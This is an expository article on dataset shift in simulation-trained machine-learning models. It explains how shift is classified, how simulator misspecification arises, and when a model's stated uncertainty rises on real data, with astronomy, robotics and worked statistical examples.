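# Dataset shift from simulations to real observations: when a model's uncertainty rises, when it does not, and how to test it

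## Training on simulations and predicting on real data

Dataset shift is a mismatch between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it receives in use. Training on simulations is a common cause. In astronomy, particle physics, robotics and other fields, researchers choose parameter values and use a program called a simulator to generate artificial observations from them. They train models on these observations and then apply the models to real ones, which never match the artificial ones exactly. Many of these models also output an uncertainty with each prediction, and researchers have to decide whether an uncertainty based on simulations is reliable for real data.

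### Why researchers train on simulations

Every simulated example comes with its correct answer, because whoever ran the simulator chose that answer beforehand. Simulated examples are also easier to produce in large numbers. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) name hardware cost, dependence on people and the difficulty of automation as bottlenecks for collecting real robot data, whereas a simulator can run many robots in parallel and faster than real time.

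A robotics example is the task of working out a humanoid robot's joint angles from ordinary video. Real training data would have to pair video with synchronized readings from the robot's joint sensors, across many robot designs, and that is expensive to collect. Jiang, Heyrman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision as Proprioception*, instead transferred recorded human movements to sixteen humanoid designs and rendered them under random lighting, scenery and camera angles. This gave them 128,000 images, each with the exact joint angles behind it. The part of their system that predicts joint angles learned from these images alone. They then tested it on video of three real robots with sensor readings to compare against, and its joint-angle error was 18 to 32% lower than that of the best competing method on each robot. (That figure compares methods on real video. It does not measure how much accuracy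 the model lost between rendered and real images.)

In astronomy, the true values often cannot be measured. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio dishes, observed the black holes at the centers of the galaxy M87 and the Milky Way in 2017, but no instrument can directly measure how fast either one spins. Janssen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope III*, trained neural networks on synthetic telescope data made from simulations of magnetized gas falling into black holes. The labels were the simulations' settings, such as the black hole's spin and the magnetic state of the gas. The network for the Milky Way's black hole predicted a spin of about 0.8 to 0.9 from the real data, close to the maximum of 1. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, who could check their predictions against sensors, Janssen and colleagues could only compare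 theirs with other analyses, many of which depend on models of their own.

### Two distributions and the distance between them

Write $x$ for the input, such as an image or a set of telescope readings, and $y$ for the answer. The training distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x, y)$ describes how often each combination of input and answer turns up in the simulations. The deployment distribution $p_{\text{real}}(x, y)$ describes the same for the real cases. Dataset shift means that

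$$p_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{real}}(x, y).$$

No simulator is perfect, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, so a model trained on simulations always faces some shift, though its size and kind vary. The joint distribution of inputs and answers, whether simulated or real, factors into $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how common an input is and $p(y \mid x)$ is how the answer is distributed given that input. If only $p(x)$ differs between simulated and real data, the shift is called covariate shift. If the simulator lacks some real process, $p(y \mid x)$ can be wrong too, and the model then learns a false relation between input and answer.

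The support of a distribution is the region where it puts any probability. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a region where the training distribution has little or no probability. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, illustrate this with a toy simulator of a ball throw. The simulator takes an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, applies a fixed force, adds a weak random tailwind and some measurement error, and returns the distance. If a strong gust carries a real ball farther than any simulated one, or somebody throws the ball backwards and the distance is negative, the observation has no counterpart in the simulations.

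Defining out-of-distribution inputs as those with "little or no" probability makes being out-of-distribution a matter of degree. This is necessary because a bell curve has positive density everywhere. A value six standard deviations from the mean is therefore inside the support, but a million simulated draws would almost certainly contain nothing like it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) separates near from far out-of-distribution samples when discussing how hard they are to detect.

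Sparse regions can also lie inside the range that the simulations cover. The black-hole simulations used only certain spin values, including the neighboring values −0.5 and −0.94 (the minus sign means that the gas orbits against the spin). For M87 the network favored these two values, and Janssen and colleagues argue that the best-fitting spin probably lies between them, where they had no simulations. They also found that small changes in the parameters can alter the telescope data considerably, so a gap between simulated parameter values may also leave a gap in the data used to train the network.

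Dataset shift is a difference between two distributions, while "out of distribution" describes a single input, so shift can occur without any input being out of distribution. This happens when the real cases all fall in one region that the simulations cover well. It also happens when the real inputs look like the simulated ones but the simulator gives the wrong answers for them.

### The predictive distribution and its two parts

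Many models return a probability distribution over possible answers instead of a single answer. The spread of this predictive distribution is the model's reported uncertainty. The error is the distance between the prediction and the true value, and it can be large even when the reported uncertainty is small. For example, a model can output 50 ± 1 when the true value is 70.

In the usual Bayesian form, the predictive distribution averages over every relation between input and answer that the training data leave plausible:

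$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Here $D$ is the training set and $w$ is one candidate relation, for instance one setting of a neural network's weights. The factor $p(w \mid D)$ is the plausibility of that candidate after training. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use the law of total variance to split the spread in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{w \mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

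The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, is the variance the answer would still have if a candidate relation were exactly right, averaged over all the candidates. The second term, epistemic uncertainty, is the variance of the candidates' mean predictions, and it comes from not knowing the right relation. Suppose two equally plausible networks receive the same input. One predicts 10 and the other 14, each with a standard deviation of 3. The aleatoric variance is 9 and the epistemic variance is 4, so the total variance is 13, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6.

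What counts as aleatoric uncertainty depends partly on the model, as Haußmann and colleagues stress. In the ball-throw simulator, the tailwind counts as noise, so its effect is aleatoric. If someone recorded the wind and gave it to the model as a second input, much of the scatter it causes would become predictable.

More importantly for simulation-trained models, the epistemic term leaves out errors in the simulator itself. It measures disagreement among relations that fit the training data, which here are simulations. With a flexible enough network and unlimited simulated throws, these relations all converge on the simulator's own relation and the epistemic term goes to zero, even if the simulator treats the wind incorrectly.

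### Neural posterior estimation

One widely used method, neural posterior estimation, shows how completely the simulator can determine what a model learns. Its purpose is to infer the parameters behind an observation, so the answer $y$ is now a set of simulator parameters, usually written $\theta$. The "posterior" is the probability distribution over those parameters once the observation is in hand. For the ball throw, Deistler and colleagues proceed as follows:

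1. Draw 1,000 throwing angles from a prior, a distribution that expresses which angles are plausible before anyone has measured anything.
2. Run the simulator once for each angle and record the distance.
3. Train a neural network that takes a distance as input and outputs a distribution over angles. Training rewards the network for giving high probability to the angle that actually produced each distance.
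4. Feed in the observed distance and read off the distribution.

The result for a distance of 13 meters has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there, while one in between goes too far. Much of the method's appeal is that the trained network can process any number of further observations without new simulations.

The reward in step 3 takes the form of a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible:

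$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(\theta, x) \sim p_{\text{train}}(\theta, x)}\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\big].$$

The network, with weights $\phi$, outputs the distribution $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$. The loss is large when this distribution gives the true parameters a low probability. The average runs over simulated pairs, and no real observation appears anywhere in it. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, rewrites the loss in a way that makes the consequences easier to see:

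$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{train}}(x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\big)\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. A perfectly trained network therefore reproduces $p_{\text{train}}(\theta \mid x)$, the posterior implied by the simulator and the prior.

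The simulator determines both the weights and the target in this formula. Each input is weighted by how often the simulations produce it, so the network's output on an input they never produce has no effect on the loss. The target is the simulator's relation between observation and parameters, which the network learns whether or not it is correct.

In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) start from an ideal training objective that averages over real observations. They average over simulated observations instead because there may be too few real ones, and they note that this tacitly assumes the two distributions are the same. However, even the ideal objective keeps the simulator's posterior as its target. Training on many real observations without known parameter values would therefore correct how much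 each observation counts in the average, but it would not correct a false relation between parameters and observations in the simulator.

The network also keeps the prior from step 1 when it is applied to real data. In cosmology, *Mitigating baryonic effects in weak lensing with higher-order statistics* (2026) notes that the network approximates the posterior under whatever prior generated the training set, which in that case was nearly uniform over the chosen parameter ranges. For a single universe, that prior is a modeling choice. In a catalog of many stars or galaxies, however, the real objects have their own distribution of parameters, which may be very different from the training prior.

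### Calibration and coverage

A model is calibrated if, for every value of $p$, the events to which it gives probability $p$ happen with frequency $p$. For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true answer. A model's 90% intervals have correct coverage if they contain the true answer in 90% of cases. If they contain it in only 70%, the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident.

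Both are averages over some population of cases, so they can hide poor performance on part of it. Intervals that contain the truth 99% of the time for three quarters of the inputs and 63% of the time for the remaining quarter have 90% coverage overall. If the harder inputs make up more than a quarter of the cases in deployment, overall coverage will be lower even though the model is the same.

For a simulation-trained model, the population is usually a set of held-back simulations, because their answers are known. A good result on these simulations shows that the network has learned the simulator's posterior well. Thiele states that such calibration tests cannot reveal a wrong simulator, because they never refer to the observed data. Low error on held-back simulations cannot reveal one either. *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope II* (2025), the companion paper that describes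 the black-hole networks, warns that low errors on synthetic data are easy to achieve, particularly when the simulation is too simple.

### Two senses of "uncertain"

"The model is uncertain about this case" can mean that the model outputs a wide distribution, or that the user has reason to doubt the output, whatever its width. The 13-meter throw is uncertain only in the first sense. The model's distribution is spread over two ranges of angles, and if the simulator is right, that spread is correct and the user can rely on it.

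Dataset shift always bears on the second sense. Calibration on simulations is evidence about simulated cases, and applying it to real cases requires a further argument that the differences between the two do no harm. Shift may or may not also widen the distribution. Haußmann and colleagues classify doubt about a model's domain of validity as a form of epistemic uncertainty, but add that whether an estimator's output reflects it depends on the method, since most methods are calibrated only for test data from the training distribution.

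A model's uncertainty sometimes rises on data unlike its training data, and sometimes does not. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes show a model trained on a sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, whose stated uncertainty grows outside that range, where its predictions also go wrong. The notes also include a network trained on images of handwritten digits that gives very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing. For neural posterior estimation, Deistler and colleagues warn against relying on the posterior to become very wide when an observation falls outside the simulated range, as with the ball that caught the gust. The networks can behave erratically there and often return spurious posteriors.

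The black-hole networks gave wider distributions on the real telescope data than on simulated validation data. Janssen and colleagues attribute this to physics missing from the simulations, incomplete sampling of the parameters, or both. Most of the posteriors for the Milky Way's black hole were still relatively narrow, which they take as a sign that the simulations describe that object quite well. They may be right, but narrow posteriors alone cannot establish this, because Schmitt and colleagues found in their experiments that posteriors from a wrong simulator can also look legitimate.

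## Listing how the simulations may differ from reality

A simulator may leave out a real process. Even an accurate simulator can produce misleading training data if its users run it on a different mix of cases from the one in the real observations. Both are dataset shift, but they affect a model differently and need different remedies, so anyone judging a simulation-trained model should first list the plausible differences between the simulations and reality. Researchers usually classify these differences by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and outputs changes.

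### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and answers factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

Each named kind of shift changes one factor and keeps its partner fixed.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ |
| Concept shift, where inputs cause the answer | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ |
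| Concept shift, where the answer causes the inputs | $p(x \mid y)$ | $p(y)$ |

Changing a factor in one factorization of $p(x, y)$ usually changes factors in the other. Under label shift, for instance, the change in $p(y)$ generally changes both $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$, while $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed.

"Covariate shift" is the oldest term for a shift in the inputs ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable). Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, defined it as a difference between the density of the inputs in the observed data and their density where the model's predictions will be used. The term "dataset shift" comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama, Schwaighofer and Lawrence. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view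 on dataset shift in classification*, compared the existing definitions and proposed the ones in the table. They call label shift "prior probability shift", as the 2009 book does.

Definitions of these terms still vary, and some contradict each other. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found some definitions of covariate shift that require $p(y \mid x)$ to stay fixed and others that define it as a change in $p(y \mid x)$. *Machine Learning* by Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, uses "covariate shift" and "domain shift" for any mismatch between the joint distributions in training and in use. Its example is a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on well-lit studio photographs and then used on dim indoor pictures taken through a scratched lens. In the table's terms, the scratched lens changes $p(x \mid y)$, because it changes what a photograph of a cat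 looks like. Storkey's chapter in the 2009 book reserves "domain shift" for changes in measurement like this one. The physics chapter also mentions "internal covariate shift", which is a drift in the values inside a network during training and is unrelated to deployment.

Not all physicists use the broad sense. *On Relating Uncertainties in Machine Learning and High Energy Physics* (Kagan, 2022) gives the narrow definitions, with concept shift as a change in $p(x \mid y)$ at fixed $p(y)$. If a paper reports that its method handles covariate shift, readers should check which factor changed.

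### Why the direction of the problem matters

The same change in the world can be covariate shift for one model and label shift for another. In the ball throw example, suppose the training angles are spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, but real throwers prefer steep throws. For a model that predicts distance from angle, the angle is the input, so only $p(x)$ has changed. Each angle still leads to the same distances, and the model's predictions remain correct.

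For a model that infers the angle from the distance, the angle is the answer, so the change is label shift. If real throwers choose the high angle behind a 13-meter throw three times as often as the low one, the posterior's high peak deserves three times as much weight, relative to the low peak, as the model gives it. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

$$p_{\text{real}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{real}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}.$$

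The effect can be large when the class of interest is rare. Duarte and colleagues note that physicists often train a classifier on equal numbers of signal and background events, although signal may be very rare in the experiment or may not exist at all. Suppose such a classifier gives an event a 99% probability of being signal. If only one real event in a thousand is signal, the correct probability is about 9%, even if the simulator describes both kinds of event perfectly.

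Moreno-Torres and colleagues base their definitions on whether the inputs cause the answer or the answer causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Storkey gives an example of the first kind, predicting the risk of lung cancer in five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke, but it does not change the risk for a person with given habits, so the model needs no correction. Spam filtering is of the second kind, because whether an email is spam determines which words it contains. If the share of spam rises, the filter should assign a higher probability of spam to an email with the same words. Storkey also warns that, for any model of $p(y \mid x)$, good performance without a shift is no evidence of good performance after one.

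Neural posterior estimation infers causes (the parameters) from their effects (the observations). A difference between the real and simulated populations is therefore label shift, and the network's posteriors need correcting for it.

Covariate shift can still occur in such problems. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict the term to problems in which the inputs cause the answer, but this seems too strict for work with simulators. If an instrument records only observations above some threshold, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not, regardless of the direction of causation, because the selection depends only on the observation. Selection on the parameters does change $p(y \mid x)$, the relation from observation to parameters.

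### Missing domain knowledge

A simulator encodes what its developers know about how parameters lead to observations, as the factor $p(x \mid y)$. Missing domain knowledge refers to a real process or instrument effect that the simulator omits or gets wrong, which makes this factor wrong. It is a cause of shift, while the terms in the table describe patterns of change. If the simulated parameters have the right distribution, the resulting pattern is concept shift.

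Schmitt and colleagues' experiments include two examples. One simulator places cancer cells and surrounding tissue cells on a plane but leaves out necrosis, the cell death that often occurs in a tumor's core. The other generates reaction times in a psychological experiment but leaves out participants who guess quickly because they are not paying attention, or who respond very slowly because their minds wander. In both cases the simulator's parameters are still meaningful, but the observations no longer depend on them as they do in the simulation.

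A simulator can also omit a parameter. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator whose output depends only on $\theta_1$, while the real observation depends on both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. This breaks the assumption, made by some correction methods, that a real observation gives no further information about the parameters once its simulated counterpart is known.

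Particle physicists commonly include an effect of uncertain size in the simulator as a nuisance parameter, a quantity that affects the data but is of no interest in itself, such as an error in the detector's energy scale. Kagan equates what machine-learning researchers call domain shift with what physicists call systematic uncertainty, and points out that physicists parameterize the possible variations and can often constrain them with separate measurements. This gives them a family of simulated distributions instead of one. According to Duarte and colleagues, they hope that the family is flexible enough to include the true distribution; to the extent that it is not, the simulator is still missing knowledge.

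Missing knowledge and a changed population can occur together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention shifts in which both factors change only for completeness, because they consider them rarer than the others and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". With simulators, both probably often change, because the training prior is often chosen for convenience and no simulator is perfect.

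### Two definitions of a misspecified simulator

Researchers who infer parameters from simulations usually talk about misspecification rather than shift, and they use the word in two senses. The older sense comes from ordinary statistics. A simulator is well specified if some parameter value $\theta^*$ makes it reproduce the real data distribution $p^*(x)$,

$$\exists\, \theta^* : \; p(x \mid \theta^*) = p^*(x),$$

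and misspecified if no value does. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explain what exact Bayesian inference does with a misspecified simulator. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around a "pseudo-true" value, the one whose simulated distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real one. The posterior therefore becomes more and more certain of a best fit. Ruhlmann and colleagues object that this best fit is generally of little use when the parameter has a real-world meaning, because a physicist wants the actual value of the quantity.

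The newer sense compares the simulated data as a whole with the real data. Schmitt and colleagues average the simulator over the prior,

$$p_{\text{sim}}(x) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

and call the combination of simulator and prior misspecified if the distance between $p_{\text{sim}}(x)$ and $p^*(x)$ reaches a chosen threshold. They include the prior because, even if a suitable $\theta^*$ exists, a prior that rarely draws values near it leaves the network with few relevant examples.

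They checked this on a simple problem, estimating the two means of a two-dimensional normal distribution from 100 data points. They kept the simulator correct but shifted or rescaled the prior that generated the test cases, then compared the network's posterior means with the exact ones. The network's error generally grew with the mismatch, so a wrong prior harmed inference much as a wrong simulator did.

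The older definition leaves out the prior, and Kelly and colleagues treat a conflict between prior and data as a separate problem. Deistler and colleagues count both as misspecification but distinguish between them, and the ball throw shows why this is useful. The strong gust is a fault of the simulator, which has no such wind. The existing simulator could handle the backwards throw, but the prior excludes negative angles, so the fault there is in the prior. With a wider prior, however, many simulations use parameter values whose results look nothing like any real observation.

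Both definitions are about reproducing data, and neither guarantees a correct answer. Ruhlmann and colleagues give a Gaussian example in which the simulator is well specified under the older definition but still gives biased estimates of the parameter. They therefore call a model misspecified if the simulator, the prior or the noise has an unacceptably large mismatch with reality. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) calls the distance in the newer definition the "simulation-to-reality gap" and cautions that its size alone does not determine whether the posterior can be meaningfully corrected.

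"Misspecified" has yet another meaning in the literature on covariate shift. Several chapters of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* use it for a predictive model that is too simple to express the true relation, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.

### Sorting uncertainty by the knowledge a model lacks

Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, start from the input and ask what the network would need to know to handle it. Their classification has three parts:

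- In-domain uncertainty concerns an input from the training distribution. The network may explain it poorly because of flaws in its design or training, or because the problem is inherently ambiguous.
- Domain-shift uncertainty concerns an input from a shifted version of the training distribution, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. The network can still apply some of what it has learned.
- Out-of-domain uncertainty concerns an input far from anything in training, such as a bird shown to a network that has learned only cats and dogs. What it has learned does not apply.

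A real observation with somewhat more noise than the simulated training data is like the blurred dog, and an object the simulator could never produce is like the bird. Gawlikowski and colleagues say that adding training data from the shifted domain can reduce domain-shift uncertainty, though it is difficult, if not impossible, to anticipate every error that might cause such a shift.

This classification helps in thinking about coverage of the input space, but it assumes that the training labels are right. If the model learns a false relation from the simulator, it can still give a wrong answer for an observation that counts as in-domain. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) observe that the estimation methods in the survey do not distinguish between the sources of uncertainty it lists. They treat the process that generates the data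 as a separate source, and they urge extreme care with calibration if that process changes between training and deployment. They also reject the common view that a flexible enough network makes uncertainty about the model negligible, because that view assumes that every relevant input is available and free of measurement error.

### A worked example

A problem small enough to solve exactly shows how differently these mismatches behave. A simulator draws a quantity $t$ from $N(0, 1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then adds noise, also from $N(0, 1)$, to produce the observation $x$. The task is to infer $t$ from $x$. On average, half of any observed value comes from $t$ and half from the noise, so the exact posterior under the simulator is

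$$t \mid x \sim N\!\left(\tfrac{x}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The model's answer is $x/2$ with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so its 90% interval is $x/2 \pm 1.16$. We consider four ways reality could differ from the simulator. The table's last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real inputs from the simulated ones.

| What differs in reality | Correct answer | Model's answer | Coverage of the 90% interval | Distance between inputs |
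|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: only $x$ above 4 is observed | $x/2$ | right | 90% | 6.06 |
| Case 2: $t$ comes from $N(2, 1)$ | $x/2 + 1$ | 1 too low | 59% | 1.00 |
| Case 3: the instrument adds 1 | $x/2 - 0.5$ | 0.5 too high | 82% | 0.25 |
| Case 4: the instrument adds 1 and $t$ comes from $N(-1, 1)$ | $x/2 - 1$ | 1 too high | 59% | 0 |

Case 1 is covariate shift. The selection acts only on $x$, so the relation from $x$ to $t$ is the same as in the simulations, and the exact answer remains right. A trained network may still do badly, because only about 23 of every 10,000 simulations have $x$ above 4. A straight-line model would be safe here, since the true relation is a straight line, but a flexible network has few examples to constrain it in this region. If the true relation were a curve, a straight line fitted to all the simulations could be a reasonable overall compromise but fit poorly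 where the real data lie. Storkey uses a similar picture to explain why covariate shift can matter to a model that is too simple.

Case 2 is label shift. The real values of $t$ average 2, close to the average of about 2.2 in case 1, yet the model is right in case 1 but wrong in case 2. In case 2 the distribution of $t$ has shifted, so the correct estimate should lean toward 2, but the model's estimate still leans toward 0. For an observation of 4, the model's estimate is 2 and the correct estimate is 3.

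In case 3 the simulator lacks an instrument effect that adds 1 to $x$. The added 1 is unrelated to $t$, but the model attributes half of it to $t$, as it does with everything else in $x$. For an observation of 4, the correct estimate of $t$ is 1.5.

Case 4 combines the instrument effect with a changed population. The instrument raises every observation by 1 and the lower values of $t$ lower the observations by 1 on average, so the real inputs have exactly the simulated distribution. The errors in the answer add up, however, because the instrument effect and the change of population should each lower the estimate by 0.5. For an observation of 4, the model's estimate is again 2, but the correct answer is 1.

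Comparing inputs cannot reveal this mismatch, however many inputs there are. The simulator also meets both definitions of "well-specified", because repeated readings of one object would follow $N(t + 1, 1)$, which the simulator reproduces at the parameter value $t + 1$, and because the distance between the real and simulated data is zero. All these inputs are in-domain under Gawlikowski and colleagues' classification. In case 1, the real inputs are farther from the simulated ones than in any other case, yet the answer is right. The distance between real and simulated inputs is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error unless one also knows which factor has changed.

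The exact posterior states an uncertainty of 0.71 in all four cases, because under this simulator the spread of $t$ does not depend on $x$. The root-mean-square error is also 0.71 in case 1, but it rises to 0.87 in case 3 and to 1.22 in cases 2 and 4. (A trained network's stated uncertainty could differ from the exact value where simulations are sparse.)

### A checklist of mismatches and cures

A list for a particular application can start from the following rows. Working out from data which rows apply is a separate and harder problem.

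| Possible mismatch | Factor that differs | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs fall where simulations are sparse, but the simulator is right there (case 1) | $p(x)$ | More simulations in that region |
| Real objects have a different distribution of parameters, within the simulated range (case 2) | $p(y)$ | A new prior |
| Real parameters lie outside the simulated range (the backwards throw) | $p(y)$ | A wider prior, and simulations to go with it |
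| The simulator lacks an effect that someone can identify (the gust, or case 3) | $p(x \mid y)$ | New physics in the simulator |
| The simulator lacks an effect that nobody has identified, or several errors cancel in the inputs (case 4) | $p(x \mid y)$, perhaps also $p(y)$ | Real observations with known answers |

More simulations cure only a shortage of simulations. In cases 2 to 4, they would only bring the network closer to a wrong answer.

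*Spectra* (2026) adapts to a changed prior at test time without changing the trained network. For simulators with a normal training prior, its benchmark reduces the prior's standard deviation to half its original value for a mild shift and to a fifth for a strong one. Adapting to a new prior this way relies on the simulator's $p(x \mid y)$ being correct. In case 4, changing the prior to the true $N(-1, 1)$ would remove only half of the error.

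One real mismatch can belong in several rows. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a coastal flood simulator that is tuned to historical storms and may underrepresent extreme winds and compound flooding, where several causes coincide. If the simulator handles extreme winds correctly but its users rarely simulated them, they need more simulations. If it cannot combine a storm surge with a swollen river, it needs new physics. According to the review, no method fully resolves the problem of a structurally wrong simulator.

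Real labels are the most general remedy because they give direct evidence of how observations relate to answers. Ruhlmann and colleagues correct a simulation-trained posterior with a small set of observations whose parameters are known from controlled experiments or much more accurate simulations, without needing to know which component of the model is wrong. But labels from a better simulator still carry that simulator's errors, and some quantities, such as the black-hole spins, have no real labels. An error like the one in case 4 could then go unnoticed unless physicists found the missing effect by other means.

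## Working out whether the stated uncertainty will rise

Before running any test, someone evaluating a simulation-trained model can work out which of the listed mismatches would widen its predictive distribution. This depends mostly on how the model produces its epistemic uncertainty, the part of its uncertainty that is supposed to reflect what it has not learned.

### Four components of epistemic uncertainty

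Haußmann and colleagues split epistemic uncertainty into four components. For a model that learns from simulations, they are:

- Training variability: the same simulations can produce different networks, because training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order.
- Data variability: another draw of simulations from the same simulator would give a somewhat different fit, even with perfect training.
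- Model bias: the chosen family of models may be unable to express the simulator's relation between input and answer, however many simulations there are.
- Domain shift: the real relation may differ from the simulator's.

Ensembles compare networks trained from different random starts, so they measure training variability. Bayesian methods and Gaussian processes measure data variability, as far as their assumptions hold. All of these methods compare candidate models from one family, so their stated uncertainty does not reflect a bias that every candidate shares.

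Haußmann and colleagues write the fourth component as a distance between two relations:

$$\Delta_{\text{shift}} = d\big(p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x),\, p_{\text{real}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Under pure covariate shift, this distance is zero because the relation between $x$ and $y$ stays the same. Data variability grows at the real inputs, where few simulations constrain that relation, so a method that registers data variability can respond to the shift. If the simulator lacks domain knowledge, the distance is greater than zero, but a method that learns only from simulations has no access to $p_{\text{real}}(y \mid x)$. Its uncertainty can rise only if the missing effect also moves the inputs to regions with few simulations.

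### The warning from a straight line

Straight-line regression shows where the rise comes from. Suppose the simulated answers follow a straight line plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and measure the inputs from their average. The fitted line at input $x$ is the mean answer plus the estimated slope times $x$. The mean answer has variance $\sigma^2/n$ for $n$ simulations, the slope has variance $\sigma^2/\sum_i x_i^2$, and the two errors are uncorrelated. The variance of the fitted mean is therefore

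$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{x^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}\right).$$

A small error in the slope barely changes the prediction near the center of the data but changes it more farther out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the simulated inputs are centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a line fitted to 100 simulations has a standard deviation of 0.10 at $x = 0$ and 0.51 at $x = 5$. With 10,000 simulations, these values fall to 0.010 and 0.051.

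Running more simulations therefore lowers the standard deviation at $x = 5$, even if the simulator is wrong there. Suppose the simulator's line has a slope of 1, but the real answer follows that line only until $x = 3$ and then stays constant. The error of the fitted mean at $x = 5$ is then about 2, which is four standard deviations with 100 simulations and 39 with 10,000. The smaller standard deviation correctly describes how well the fit has recovered the simulator's line.

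However, the epistemic standard deviation at $x = 5$ is 5.1 times that at $x = 0$ for any number of simulations. This example supports Valdenegro-Toro's advice to compare uncertainty outside the training range with uncertainty inside it. The comparison works only if the model reports the epistemic term separately. Once the noise is included, the stated standard deviation with 10,000 simulations is 1.000 at $x = 0$ and 1.001 at $x = 5$, a difference too small to notice.

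### Gaussian processes and the assumed length scale

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which the training data then narrow. Its user chooses a kernel $k(x, x')$, a rule for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $s^2 \exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs and $\ell$ is the length scale. The variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

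$$\sigma_*^2 = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The first term is the variance before training, and the second is the reduction due to the simulations. The reduction depends on $K$, the kernel values among the simulated inputs, and on $k_*$, the kernel values between those inputs and the new one. Far from all the simulations, $k_*$ goes to zero, so the variance returns to its value before training.

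Extra simulations do little to change this, unlike with the straight line. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, then $n$ simulations that all lie at least $d$ away can reduce the variance by at most $n e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$. This bound is about 0.01 for 100 simulations at least three length scales away, and about 0.001 for 10,000 simulations at least four length scales away. A hundred times as many simulations therefore move the region of nearly full uncertainty outward by only about one length scale.

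The length scale is an assumption. With one noise-free simulation and a prior standard deviation of 1, the predicted standard deviation at a distance of 2 from that simulation is 0.99 if the length scale is 1, but only 0.20 if it is 10. Users often fit the length scale to the training data, as Haußmann and colleagues note. When those data are simulations, the fitted value describes how quickly the simulator's output varies and gives no information about where the simulator becomes inaccurate.

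A return to the prior variance does not guarantee correct coverage either, because the real error may be larger than the prior allows. Haußmann and colleagues compared four methods on a one-dimensional curve with training data from a limited interval. The methods were a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network, an ensemble with an added term that pushes its members apart, and conformal prediction, which sets the width of its prediction intervals from a network's errors on held-back data. Inside the training interval, all four had close to the intended coverage. When the test also included points outside the training interval, all four clearly missed the intended coverage, and their errors no longer matched their stated uncertainties.

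### Disagreement among fitted networks

Neural networks usually have no kernel, so their epistemic uncertainty comes from comparing several networks that all fit the training data. A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a handful of networks that share a design and a training set but start from different random weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Training updates this distribution from a prior to a posterior, and each draw from the posterior is one network. In both cases, the networks are the candidate relations, and the epistemic term is their disagreement.

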